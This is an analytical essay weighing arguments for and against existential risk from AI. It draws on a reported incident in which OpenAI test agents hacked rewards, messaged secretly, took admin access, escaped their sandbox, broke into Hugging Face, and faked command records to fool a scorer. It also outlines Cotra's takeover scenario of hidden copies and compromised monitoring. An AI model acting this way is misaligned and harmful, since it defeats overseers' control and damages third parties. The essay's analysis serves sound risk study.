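For a long time, the simplest objection to the first premise was that AI systems didn't work well enough to be dangerous in this way. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues, makes a general version of this objection, arguing that deployed systems often fail at their basic task and that debates about their values overlook this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does reliably the "capability-reliability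 gap", and consider it a major barrier to useful agents.

For work done entirely on computers, the July incident weakens this objection a good deal. The agents kept going for days, divided up the work and combined several previously unknown security flaws. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. METR thinks the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

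The agents were also unreliable. They crashed their own machines, obstructed one another and were wrong about the scorer. But they still did harm, even though they failed at their assigned task. Unreliability matters less for a break-in than for a commercial product that has to work nearly every time, because a break-in only has to succeed once and 700 agents can make many attempts.

Carlsmith's second step, the incentive to build such systems, looks stronger than it did in 2021. He gave a 20% chance that developers wouldn't need general planners, because collections of specialised programs might do the work. OpenAI now trains and sells agents that delegate work to one another. Being able to break into servers is still far from outperforming the best people at military strategy or scientific research. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about reliability apply more strongly in those fields, since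 mistakes do serious harm and practice is slow.

### How a system learns the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning trains a system using only its score. OpenAI gives an old example from a boat-racing game in which the player earns points by hitting targets. Suppose each target is worth 10 points and a boat that finishes the course hits 20 of them, for 200 points. Another boat circles three targets that keep reappearing and earns 30 points a lap. After seven laps it has 210 points, and it can continue indefinitely. The designer wanted a boat that finishes the race, but training will strengthen the circling. This is *reward hacking*, which Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a robot hiding a mess from itself.

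More capable systems find more elaborate shortcuts. OpenAI describes an agent assigned to re-create a software package. It exploited a weakness in the testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the July incident. It found that agents had probed their surroundings for such shortcuts more and more often, and that training had reinforced this behavior. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the incident.

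*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the reward is correct. For example, a designer might train an AI to play a game in which a character runs through obstacles to reach a coin, and reward it only for reaching the coin. If the coin is at the right-hand edge of every training level, "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand edge" earn identical rewards, so nothing in training favours one goal over the other. If the AI learns the second goal and the designer later puts the coin in the middle, the character will jump every obstacle skilfully but run past the coin.

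OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised messaging began in a similar way. It had trained some agents to cooperate using a dedicated tool, and believes the habit carried over to agents that didn't have the tool. Messaging also helped agents do better at their tasks, so ordinary reward may explain part of the behaviour.

The sceptics' best reply is that people would catch such faults early. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. An organisation gives a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so systems that take instructions too literally shouldn't get that far. Carlsmith partly agrees. One reason he gave his third premise a probability no higher than 40% is that selecting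 strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot.

The incident supports both sides. The behaviour appeared in a test of a model that OpenAI never meant to release, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the test itself caused the damage, because the agents escaped it and got into another company's servers.

Writing in the Breakthrough Journal, two writers on technology and the environment, who say they have no expertise in AI, see no sign that the agents were acting of their own volition. By their account, training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured test environment. This is a good explanation, but it is very close to the second and third premises above, so it does little to undermine them.

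A better objection is that they see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. OpenAI's own follow-up test supports this. In that test, running models with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. However, OpenAI measured this reduction on the same kind of test, after it knew what to look for.

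The same essay calls misalignment an incoherent idea. People apply the word both to a model that obeys a request to make a biological weapon and to one that disobeys the rules of a test. It is hard to decide whose intentions count when a user wants something the developer has forbidden, but that difficulty doesn't arise with the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI had asked for it.

### What better data would change

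If the designer of the coin game added characters of every skin tone in equal numbers and labeled every image correctly, the coin would still be at the right-hand edge in every level. Balancing the data across groups cannot separate the two goals, since neither depends on the character's group. The boat race has no collected dataset to rebalance, because the training examples come from the boat's own play. It also has no wrong label to correct, because the points accurately record the targets the boat hit, and the designer's mistake was to reward hitting targets.

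Removing every stereotype from the training text of OpenAI's models would not have made 198 unsolved tasks solvable, or stopped training from rewarding an agent that copied its answer. It might have made the models fairer to job applicants.

The health-cost software also had a badly chosen measure of success, but researchers could replace it with a more direct one. A better measure is harder to find for an agent that works for days, because the developer needs to know how the agent finished the task as well as whether it did. OpenAI says it is adding programs that score both and reward an agent for stopping when a task is broken.

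Changing the training data can still help with control. Scattering the coin around the levels during training is quite an easy change, and it removes the ambiguity because running to the right-hand edge no longer reliably earns the reward. Taking the impossible tasks out of ExploitGym would have removed one of the main causes of the July attack. The Breakthrough Journal article adds that agents trained on huge amounts of human writing will naturally use human tactics, so what developers leave out of that text may also matter. But to remove an ambiguity, developers must first realize that a feature such as the coin's position might matter, and a real task has many more features than a simple game.

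### Why many goals lead to the same means

Häggström's example of resisting shutdown is one case of the fourth premise. Carlsmith extends the idea to power in general. An agent searching for a drug and one trying to win a price war have unrelated final aims, but both would do better with more computers, more money and no interruptions.

A system would need some understanding of its own situation to act on this. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which links Carlsmith's premises to more specific claims, lists as a precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. The July agents met at least part of this condition. They reasoned at length about how the scorer would judge them, and some read the published paper on the test to find out.

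OpenAI says some agents also stopped working on their own problems and looked for passwords, access and information that their tasks did not require but that might be useful to the group. By 19 July, agents had full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

The evidence about self-preservation is more mixed. METR found agents volunteering for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help other agents cheat. Some acted as recruiters and pressured agents that had little computing budget left. At least in individual agents, this doesn't look like a drive to keep running at any cost. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, lists this willingness to sacrifice for the group among the things she had not expected.

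A reader commenting on Cotra's essay suggests a simpler explanation: the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This is probably right, but it describes the mechanism in the fourth premise rather than an alternative to it. It is still uncertain how far such behaviour extends. The aims METR describes were to pass a test and to help other agents pass it, and a task that ends within days gives a system little reason to seek lasting power. Carlsmith lists the time horizon of a system's objectives as one of the factors that determine how dangerous it is.

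### Whether anyone would notice in time

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The people handling an outage in early July did not understand what the board meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, but the agents set up a new board within days. Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July. The next day, a week after Hugging Face had cut off the attackers, OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion and learned that its own models were behind it.

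METR also found that the agents worked on falsifying their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the cases METR saw were small tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. But human investigators rely on the same records, and METR could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden cases. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on deceiving people.

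These failures are weaker evidence for the fifth premise than they seem, because OpenAI had much of its protection turned off. The company has software that reads the models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The plans would have been easy to detect because the agents wrote them down, and METR noticed that the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning.

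Narayanan and Kapoor built their case on protections like these. They think safety researchers are too pessimistic about keeping capable systems from gaining power, and so rely too heavily on giving those systems the right goals. They would rather limit the systems' power with methods familiar from other kinds of engineering, such as monitoring, regular audits, automatic cut-offs, and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. They expect commercial pressure to help, and cite the self-driving car companies Cruise and Uber, whose poorer safety records contributed to their failure in that market.

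The July attack was an accidental test of this approach. Hugging Face's decision to cut off access worked, and it was the sort of defence outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But the isolated test environment was also an ordinary security measure. OpenAI had tested it beforehand, and the agents still got through by using flaws nobody had found. Joshua Saxe, a security expert formerly at Meta, told Scientific American that this sort of testing was "totally normal" and that the models' ability to affect real systems was new. He expects people to look back on the incident as a turning point.

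The hardest case Carlsmith describes is a system that behaves well because people would otherwise correct it, and misbehaves only once it has enough power that their corrections wouldn't matter. Good behaviour would then be weak evidence of safety. He says this requires a fairly specific set of incentives, so he isn't sure how common it would be. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important but ordinary engineering problem, and think defenders have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help. The July agents' behaviour doesn't settle this, because they made little effort to hide their intentions from people.

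### From one company to the whole world

The last premise has the least evidence. Carlsmith calculated that $1 trillion of damage would equal about six Hurricane Katrinas, which would be terrible but would not come close to ending human control. He thought it plausible that failures would worsen gradually and that people would respond with recalls, laws, treaties and bans. Accidents at nuclear power stations, for instance, led some countries to use much less nuclear power.

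Something like this happened on a small scale after July. OpenAI stopped the test runs, paused some training for its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also told staff to pause the relevant activity after a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Carlsmith gives several reasons such responses might fail in future. AI might improve too fast for anyone to learn from accidents, careful developers might lose business to careless ones, and some failures might stay hidden.

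Cotra is much more alarmed. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her scenario begins with agents that secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company and compromise its monitoring. They bring newer models into the group while the company hands over more of its work, and eventually governments and armies depend on systems the group controls. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months. These are her personal views, not METR's findings, and it is hard to know what being halfway to a takeover means. Investigators can at least look for hidden copies inside a company, and the later steps depend on many people continuing to trust the systems.

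*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published in Noema soon after the 2023 extinction statement, raises a more basic difficulty. AI systems need people to mine metals, run power stations, make chips and lay cables. A superintelligent system would presumably know this and want to preserve humanity, unless machines had taken over the whole chain of production. Such a takeover would be slow, partly because robots improve more slowly than software, and people would have a chance to intervene at each stage.

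Richards and colleagues' argument works better against extinction than against loss of control. Carlsmith notes that a system could get people to work for it by paying, persuading or threatening them, and in Cotra's scenario people keep supplying the computers throughout. A system that needed human workers would have no reason to kill them, but it might have good reason to stop them from switching it off. Richards and colleagues also consider manipulation, and would deal with it as companies deal with fraudulent emails, by training people and improving detection software.

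The Breakthrough Journal essay doubts that extinction is a useful test. According to the essay, a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although billions of people might die. The study did find it plausible, the essay says, that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The essay asks why a system that could take over factories on that scale could not simply make more warheads. It also says, surely correctly, that a nuclear war with some survivors would still be unthinkable.

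Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers thought had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements showed whether it would. If AI turns out to be normal technology, they argue, entrenched discrimination, lost jobs and concentrated power will matter far more than a machine takeover. Their view depends on AI spreading slowly through the economy, as electricity did. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual early effects wouldn't prove that AI is like earlier technologies. This is logically correct, because the effects could start gradually either way.

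By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, the July incident is the kind of further observation that reduces uncertainty. It makes the earlier premises harder to dismiss, because agents learned to cheat, gathered access they had no permission to use, and broke into another company more than a week before their developer realised it. It provides very little evidence about the last premise, because OpenAI was able to stop the runs when it decided to.

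### Deliberate misuse

Carlsmith's total leaves out disasters in which AI gives the wrong people more power. Someone who uses a model to help design a biological weapon supplies the goal, so the second and third premises don't apply. A model that did whatever its user wanted would make this danger worse.

Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will always be fragile, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have, such as whether a persuasive email will be used to advertise a product or to steal passwords. They would put the main defences outside the model, such as controls on buying the materials for biological weapons. The Breakthrough writers also rank misuse above misalignment, and they complain that fear of rogue agents has diverted attention from it. Their complaint resembles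 the distraction hypothesis, but the danger they consider neglected is another catastrophe rather than bias.

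## The argument that the scale of the stakes sets AI safety apart

People put an engineered plague and an AI system that nobody can switch off in the same category because humanity could lose so much from either, even though they have different causes and need different remedies. The same reasoning underlies the common claim that the subject of AI safety is "planetary-scale" and therefore different in kind from unfair loans or mistaken arrests.

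Bostrom defined an *existential risk* in 2002 as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defined it in his 2020 book *The Precipice* as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Neither definition requires anyone to die. A permanent global tyranny would qualify, but a war that killed half of humanity would not if the survivors could rebuild. People often multiply the probability of an existential catastrophe by the number of people alive, but the result is not the expected number of deaths.

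### What "planetary-scale" bundles together

The word "scale" covers at least five claims, and a person can accept some without the others. The simplest is that the danger reaches everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, insists he means "the last human drawing the last breath". Biased software, such as health risk scores, can also be applied to hundreds of millions of people, but its errors mainly harm some of them.

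Another claim is that the loss would be irreversible. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Biased software can also do irreversible harm, but its owner can still correct it for the next patient or defendant.

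A failure can be irreversible and still leave room for a second attempt. Every fatal plane crash is irreversible, yet aviation became safe by studying crashes. AI developers would lose the chance to learn this way only if the first really serious failure were also the last. OpenAI could still change its tests after the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the claim that there is no second attempt holds only if no smaller failures come before the fatal one, or if people ignore them.

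No country could protect itself alone from an uncontrollable AI system built abroad, whereas a city can also protect its residents immediately by banning police use of face recognition. According to the transcripts in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, Hinton gave a similar reason for not signing the 2023 petition to pause AI. He said that if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't, and that it would be very hard to verify whether they had. Pandemics and climate change pose the same difficulty.

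The remaining claim is that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from existing. Only this claim depends on a disputed view about what people owe to those who do not exist yet.

Size alone doesn't separate loss of control from social harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts can revise their answers over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. Five, including environmental harm and "inequality & unemployment", stayed above 10% even with practical countermeasures. The study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, which is far short of extinction. Anyone who argues that scale sets AI safety apart must therefore mean extinction or something equally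 permanent, not just very large harm.

### Hinton's comparison

Hinton left Google in 2023 and began warning about machines more intelligent than people. An interviewer asked whether he wished he had done more to support earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton replied that their worries were rather different from his, and that they "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of such machines taking over.

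Fortune (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at the company, especially after Gebru's departure. Meredith Whittaker told Fast Company that today's harms are existential for the people who suffer them, many of whom belong to groups with little power. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, responded to Hinton's warnings by asking "whose needs are being put front and center". She added in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* that present harms fall unevenly and worsen existing inequality.

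Whittaker and Hinton used the word "existential" differently. In Bostrom's sense, Hinton was right almost by definition, because a biased model cannot end the species. But his answer only ranked the outcomes, without considering how likely each was or what a senior person at Google could have done about it in 2020. Mitchell's complaint was about that last point. Hinton could have supported Gebru without doing much harm to his own cause.

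### Counting only people now alive

The expected-value argument adds probability to the comparison. Its simplest version ignores unborn people:

expected lives saved = reduction in the probability of extinction × number of people alive

With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points, from 1% to 0.99%, prevents 820,000 expected deaths. If a health programme would save 1,000 lives for the same money as the safety work, the safety work would do equally well by lowering the risk by only about 1.2 in 10 million (1,000 divided by 8.2 billion).

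The calculation assumes that the catastrophe comes soon. If it comes in sixty years, many of the 8.2 billion people alive today will already have died of other causes, and a version that counts only present people has to leave them out. The calculation also assumes that everyone dies. Humanity's permanent loss of power might be almost as bad, but including it requires deciding how many deaths it equals.

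### What the sum leaves out

Nobody knows how much it would cost to cut extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points, or whether money can do it at all. Research meant to reduce the risk could increase it, for example by helping developers build more capable systems sooner. If a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit falls from 820,000 lives to 164,000, and at even odds it falls to zero.

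*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, argues that the greatest dangers of technology have come from people using it to gather power and wealth. It adds that the industry leaders who signed the statement are in the best position to do that, and that rules aimed at future rogue systems would strengthen them further. High stakes do not answer this political objection, because they also increase the damage a mistaken policy would do.

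It would also be hard to tell whether a project to prevent extinction had worked. Researchers can relabel the data behind a hospital's risk score and count how many more sick Black patients get help, but a world that avoids extinction looks the same whether the safety work succeeded or the danger was never there. One substitute is a conditional forecast, an estimate of how the risk would change if something else happened first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of predictions by AI models, includes such forecasts for faster and slower progress in AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists conditional forecasting among the unsolved problems, although AI forecasters now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

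A wrongful night in a cell adds nothing to the sum, because nobody dies. The sum could include it by counting lost time. If biased tools took a year of freedom from each of a million people, the loss would be a million years, or 20,000 lives at 50 years each. A cut in extinction risk of about 2.4 in a million would match it. Counting time this way makes injustice seem minor, and it misdescribes the complaint. A defendant jailed because of a biased score objects to how the court treated him, and would still object if he had lost only a few weeks.

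### Where the probabilities come from

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of published AI researchers since 2016. In the question people usually quote, respondents estimate how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline specified. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers responded and about half received this version of the question.

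AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, it sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% answered, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer had doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%. When the survey team pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Portfolio also reports that 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

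In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote on social media that he personally put the risk of human extinction from AI at over 10%. Others in the industry have given higher estimates, though on different terms. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

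Specialist forecasters tend to give lower numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave AI a 0.4% chance of causing extinction, while the median expert gave 3%, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* The institute later asked a panel of experts about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's figures.

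| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | At least a tenth of humanity killed | 2030 | 0.3% |
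| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | At least a tenth of humanity killed | 2050 | 2% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes and deadlines. A researcher could answer 10% to AI Impacts and 2% to the institute without contradiction if most of the danger lay after 2050 or involved disempowerment without mass death. These differences cannot reconcile Hubinger's estimate with the institute's, because extinction within ten years is a worse outcome than the one in the institute's question and has an earlier deadline than 2050.

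### Why such numbers are weak evidence

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) explains how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them predict something definite by a definite date, then waiting to see who was right. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction this way. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

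In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an estimate of extinction risk needs evidence, just as readers would ask for evidence if the two announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. A percentage looks like the product of a tested method even when it is a guess. They also argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. These are good arguments against using such an estimate to justify a policy, but they do less to show that the danger is small, because a guess can be too low as easily as too high.

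Small changes in wording have large effects on survey answers. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. The same people's answers to two such similar questions were 56 years apart, so their answers about extinction probably depend a good deal on phrasing too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts frames the extinction question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have made the survey's methods seem less robust than they are.

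Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to an audience at Harvard before a discussion of the subject. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. People who attend such an event are probably already worried. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of specialists may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Portfolio adds that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the December 2024 sample, because those companies now publish less. It isn't clear whether these effects together raise or lower the result.

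The terms of an estimate also get lost quickly. Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that correctly in its text, but the summary at the top changes it to "this decade", which has about four years left.

A low forecast of extinction risk may already account for efforts to reduce it. A reader commenting on Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimists may expect governments to restrict AI. Using their optimism as a reason not to restrict AI would then be circular.

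Averages can also mislead. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates examines estimates that multiply several uncertain probabilities, as Carlsmith's does. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and each has either a 10% or a 90% chance, with both equally likely. The average risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But in seven of the eight possible combinations the risk is 8.1% or less, and the eighth, at 72.9%, pulls the average up. Bates concludes that low-risk worlds are more likely than people intuitively expect. This usefully corrects the impression that the danger is moderate in every case, but the expected-value argument uses the average, so the expected number of deaths stays the same.

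AI models don't offer an independent check on researchers' estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the median in the latest survey of researchers, but the models were presumably trained on text in which people repeat such estimates.

The surveys show that many people who know the field don't regard the risk as negligible, but a government can't use them to determine whether the true figure is 1% or 20%. Hanania observes that a quarter of researchers in the latest survey put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

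### How low a probability can be and still matter

The philosopher Huw Price thinks a regulator doesn't need agreement on the probability of extinction. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) sets out the risk-management principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was replying to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with today's risks.

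Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 with seven people aboard after managers overruled engineers who feared that cold weather would damage its seals. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Price wants a much stricter standard for AI and suggests that of commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, aviation has roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

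Price's comparison with aviation is cruder than he admits. Aviation's figure is a risk per flight, and there are tens of millions of flights a year, so a few serious accidents happen in most years. Price doesn't say what would count as one flight for AI. It could be a single training run, a model's release or the whole development of the technology, and the choice enormously changes the total risk permitted. His conclusion still holds, however, because nearly all the estimates people give are thousands of times above one in 10 million. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's 2% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity, or 820 million people, by 2050 implies at least 16 million expected deaths.

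Price also puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it would be far worse than investigating it needlessly. His principle concerns when to take a risk seriously, and doesn't establish how much to spend on it or imply that people should neglect bias to address it. Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and calls the recent polarisation a "wholly unnecessary distraction".

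Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, accepts that risks need ranking but would rank an escaped virus above an escaped AI. If he had to choose between them, he says in Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026), "The worry is the virus." The article treats as low Ord's estimate of a 1-in-30 chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic this century. Ord's book puts the chance from AI at 1 in 10, and both estimates are very high by Price's standard.

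### Tiny probabilities and future generations

Critics compare the argument to *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the man thinks the promise is, the stranger can name a reward large enough that the expected value favours handing over the wallet. A rule that requires him to hand it over must be faulty, and critics worry that expected-value arguments about extinction use the same rule.

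Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He is right about the risk as a whole, but a donor has to consider the effect of a single project, which may change the risk by only 1.2 in 10 million. A fire inspection also has a very small chance of preventing a death, but inspectors can estimate that chance from records of many fires, while a donor to AI safety has nothing similar.

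*Longtermism*, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, makes the problem much worse. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that if a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years, about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length would lie ahead. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives, compared with 82 if only people now alive count. Almost any conceivable effect on the risk outweighs almost any present injustice if we use Bostrom's figure, while an argument that counts only people now alive has to show that extinction is substantially probable and that there is a realistic way to make it less likely.

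The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" that calculations like Bostrom's go wrong even if future people count as much as people alive today. One mistake is to overlook that humanity must survive every century to last a billion years, while a project today mostly affects this one. He argues that longtermists also tend to overlook the risks that would remain after such a project and to assume very large future populations.

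A simple model of the kind Thorstad uses shows how much the remaining risks matter. Let r be the chance of extinction in each century and v the value of a century of human life. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + (1 − r)³v + … = v(1 − r)/r

If people removed all the risk for this century but none for later ones, this century's value would be certain and the total would rise to v + v(1 − r)/r, which equals v/r. The gain is exactly v, one century of human life, whatever r is. Suppose r is 1 in 6, Ord's estimate for all existential risks over the next hundred years. Humanity can then expect five more centuries' worth of value, and removing this century's risk would raise that to six.

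The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Ord hopes humanity will reach what he calls existential security, a state in which the risk is low and people keep it low. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, surviving the present century would add 10,000 centuries to humanity's expected future, and cutting the present risk by one percentage point would add 100. Under a constant risk of 1 in 6, the same cut adds 0.06. The longtermist argument therefore depends on a prediction that the risk will be unusually high for the next few generations and unusually low after that. That is possible, but the evidence for it is even weaker than the evidence about AI.

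Thorstad's criticism has little force against the version of the argument that counts only people now alive, because that version includes at most one generation's worth of lives. *The basic argument for AI safety* relies on this more modest version. It argues that people can't rule out superintelligence within five years, should give it at least a 1% chance, and shouldn't neglect a credible near-term threat of extinction. A commenter objects that the chance for any given decade starts far below 1% and that current language models give no reason to raise it. This disagreement is about technology rather than the moral status of future generations, since even someone who gives future generations no weight can have an interest in not being killed.

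### Claims that do not add up across people

Some philosophers reject adding up harms across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment in a television station, who will suffer painful electric shocks until someone interrupts the broadcast of a football match. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many millions are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his and the viewers' small complaints don't combine into a big one. On this view, a large population cannot by itself outweigh one person seriously harmed by an unjust system.

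Each victim of extinction would lose as much as a person can lose, unlike someone who misses a football match. But cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points raises each person's chance of survival by only 1 in 10,000. If people compare their prospects in advance, a defendant who will certainly spend extra months in jail because of a biased score may have the stronger claim. If they compare outcomes afterwards, either nobody has died or everyone has the gravest possible complaint. Philosophers in Scanlon's tradition disagree about which comparison is right, so refusing to add up losses across people doesn't automatically favour work on bias.

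Many duties of justice also don't compete with AI safety. A hospital that ranks its patients with faulty software owes them a correct ranking, and it can't excuse a wrong one by pointing to a larger danger that it has no power to reduce. The expected-value argument applies better to a foundation or government deciding how to spend uncommitted money.

### Gebru and Torres on the movements behind the argument

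In a 2024 article, "The TESCREAL bundle", Gebru and Torres attack the argument by criticising its origins. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These are overlapping movements whose members broadly hope that technology or careful calculation will greatly improve the human condition. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the same utopian hopes inspire both the race to build artificial general intelligence (machines as capable as people at nearly everything) and the warnings about the technology. In their view, both concentrate power and harm marginalised groups.

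They have some evidence for the argument's ancestry. For example, Bostrom's 2002 paper listed "dysgenic" pressures, the idea that less able people might have more children, among possible existential risks. But an argument can be correct despite disreputable origins, and people can multiply a probability by the number of people alive without wanting digital minds or settlements in space. Price drew his principle from risk management and supported it with cases such as the *Challenger* disaster.

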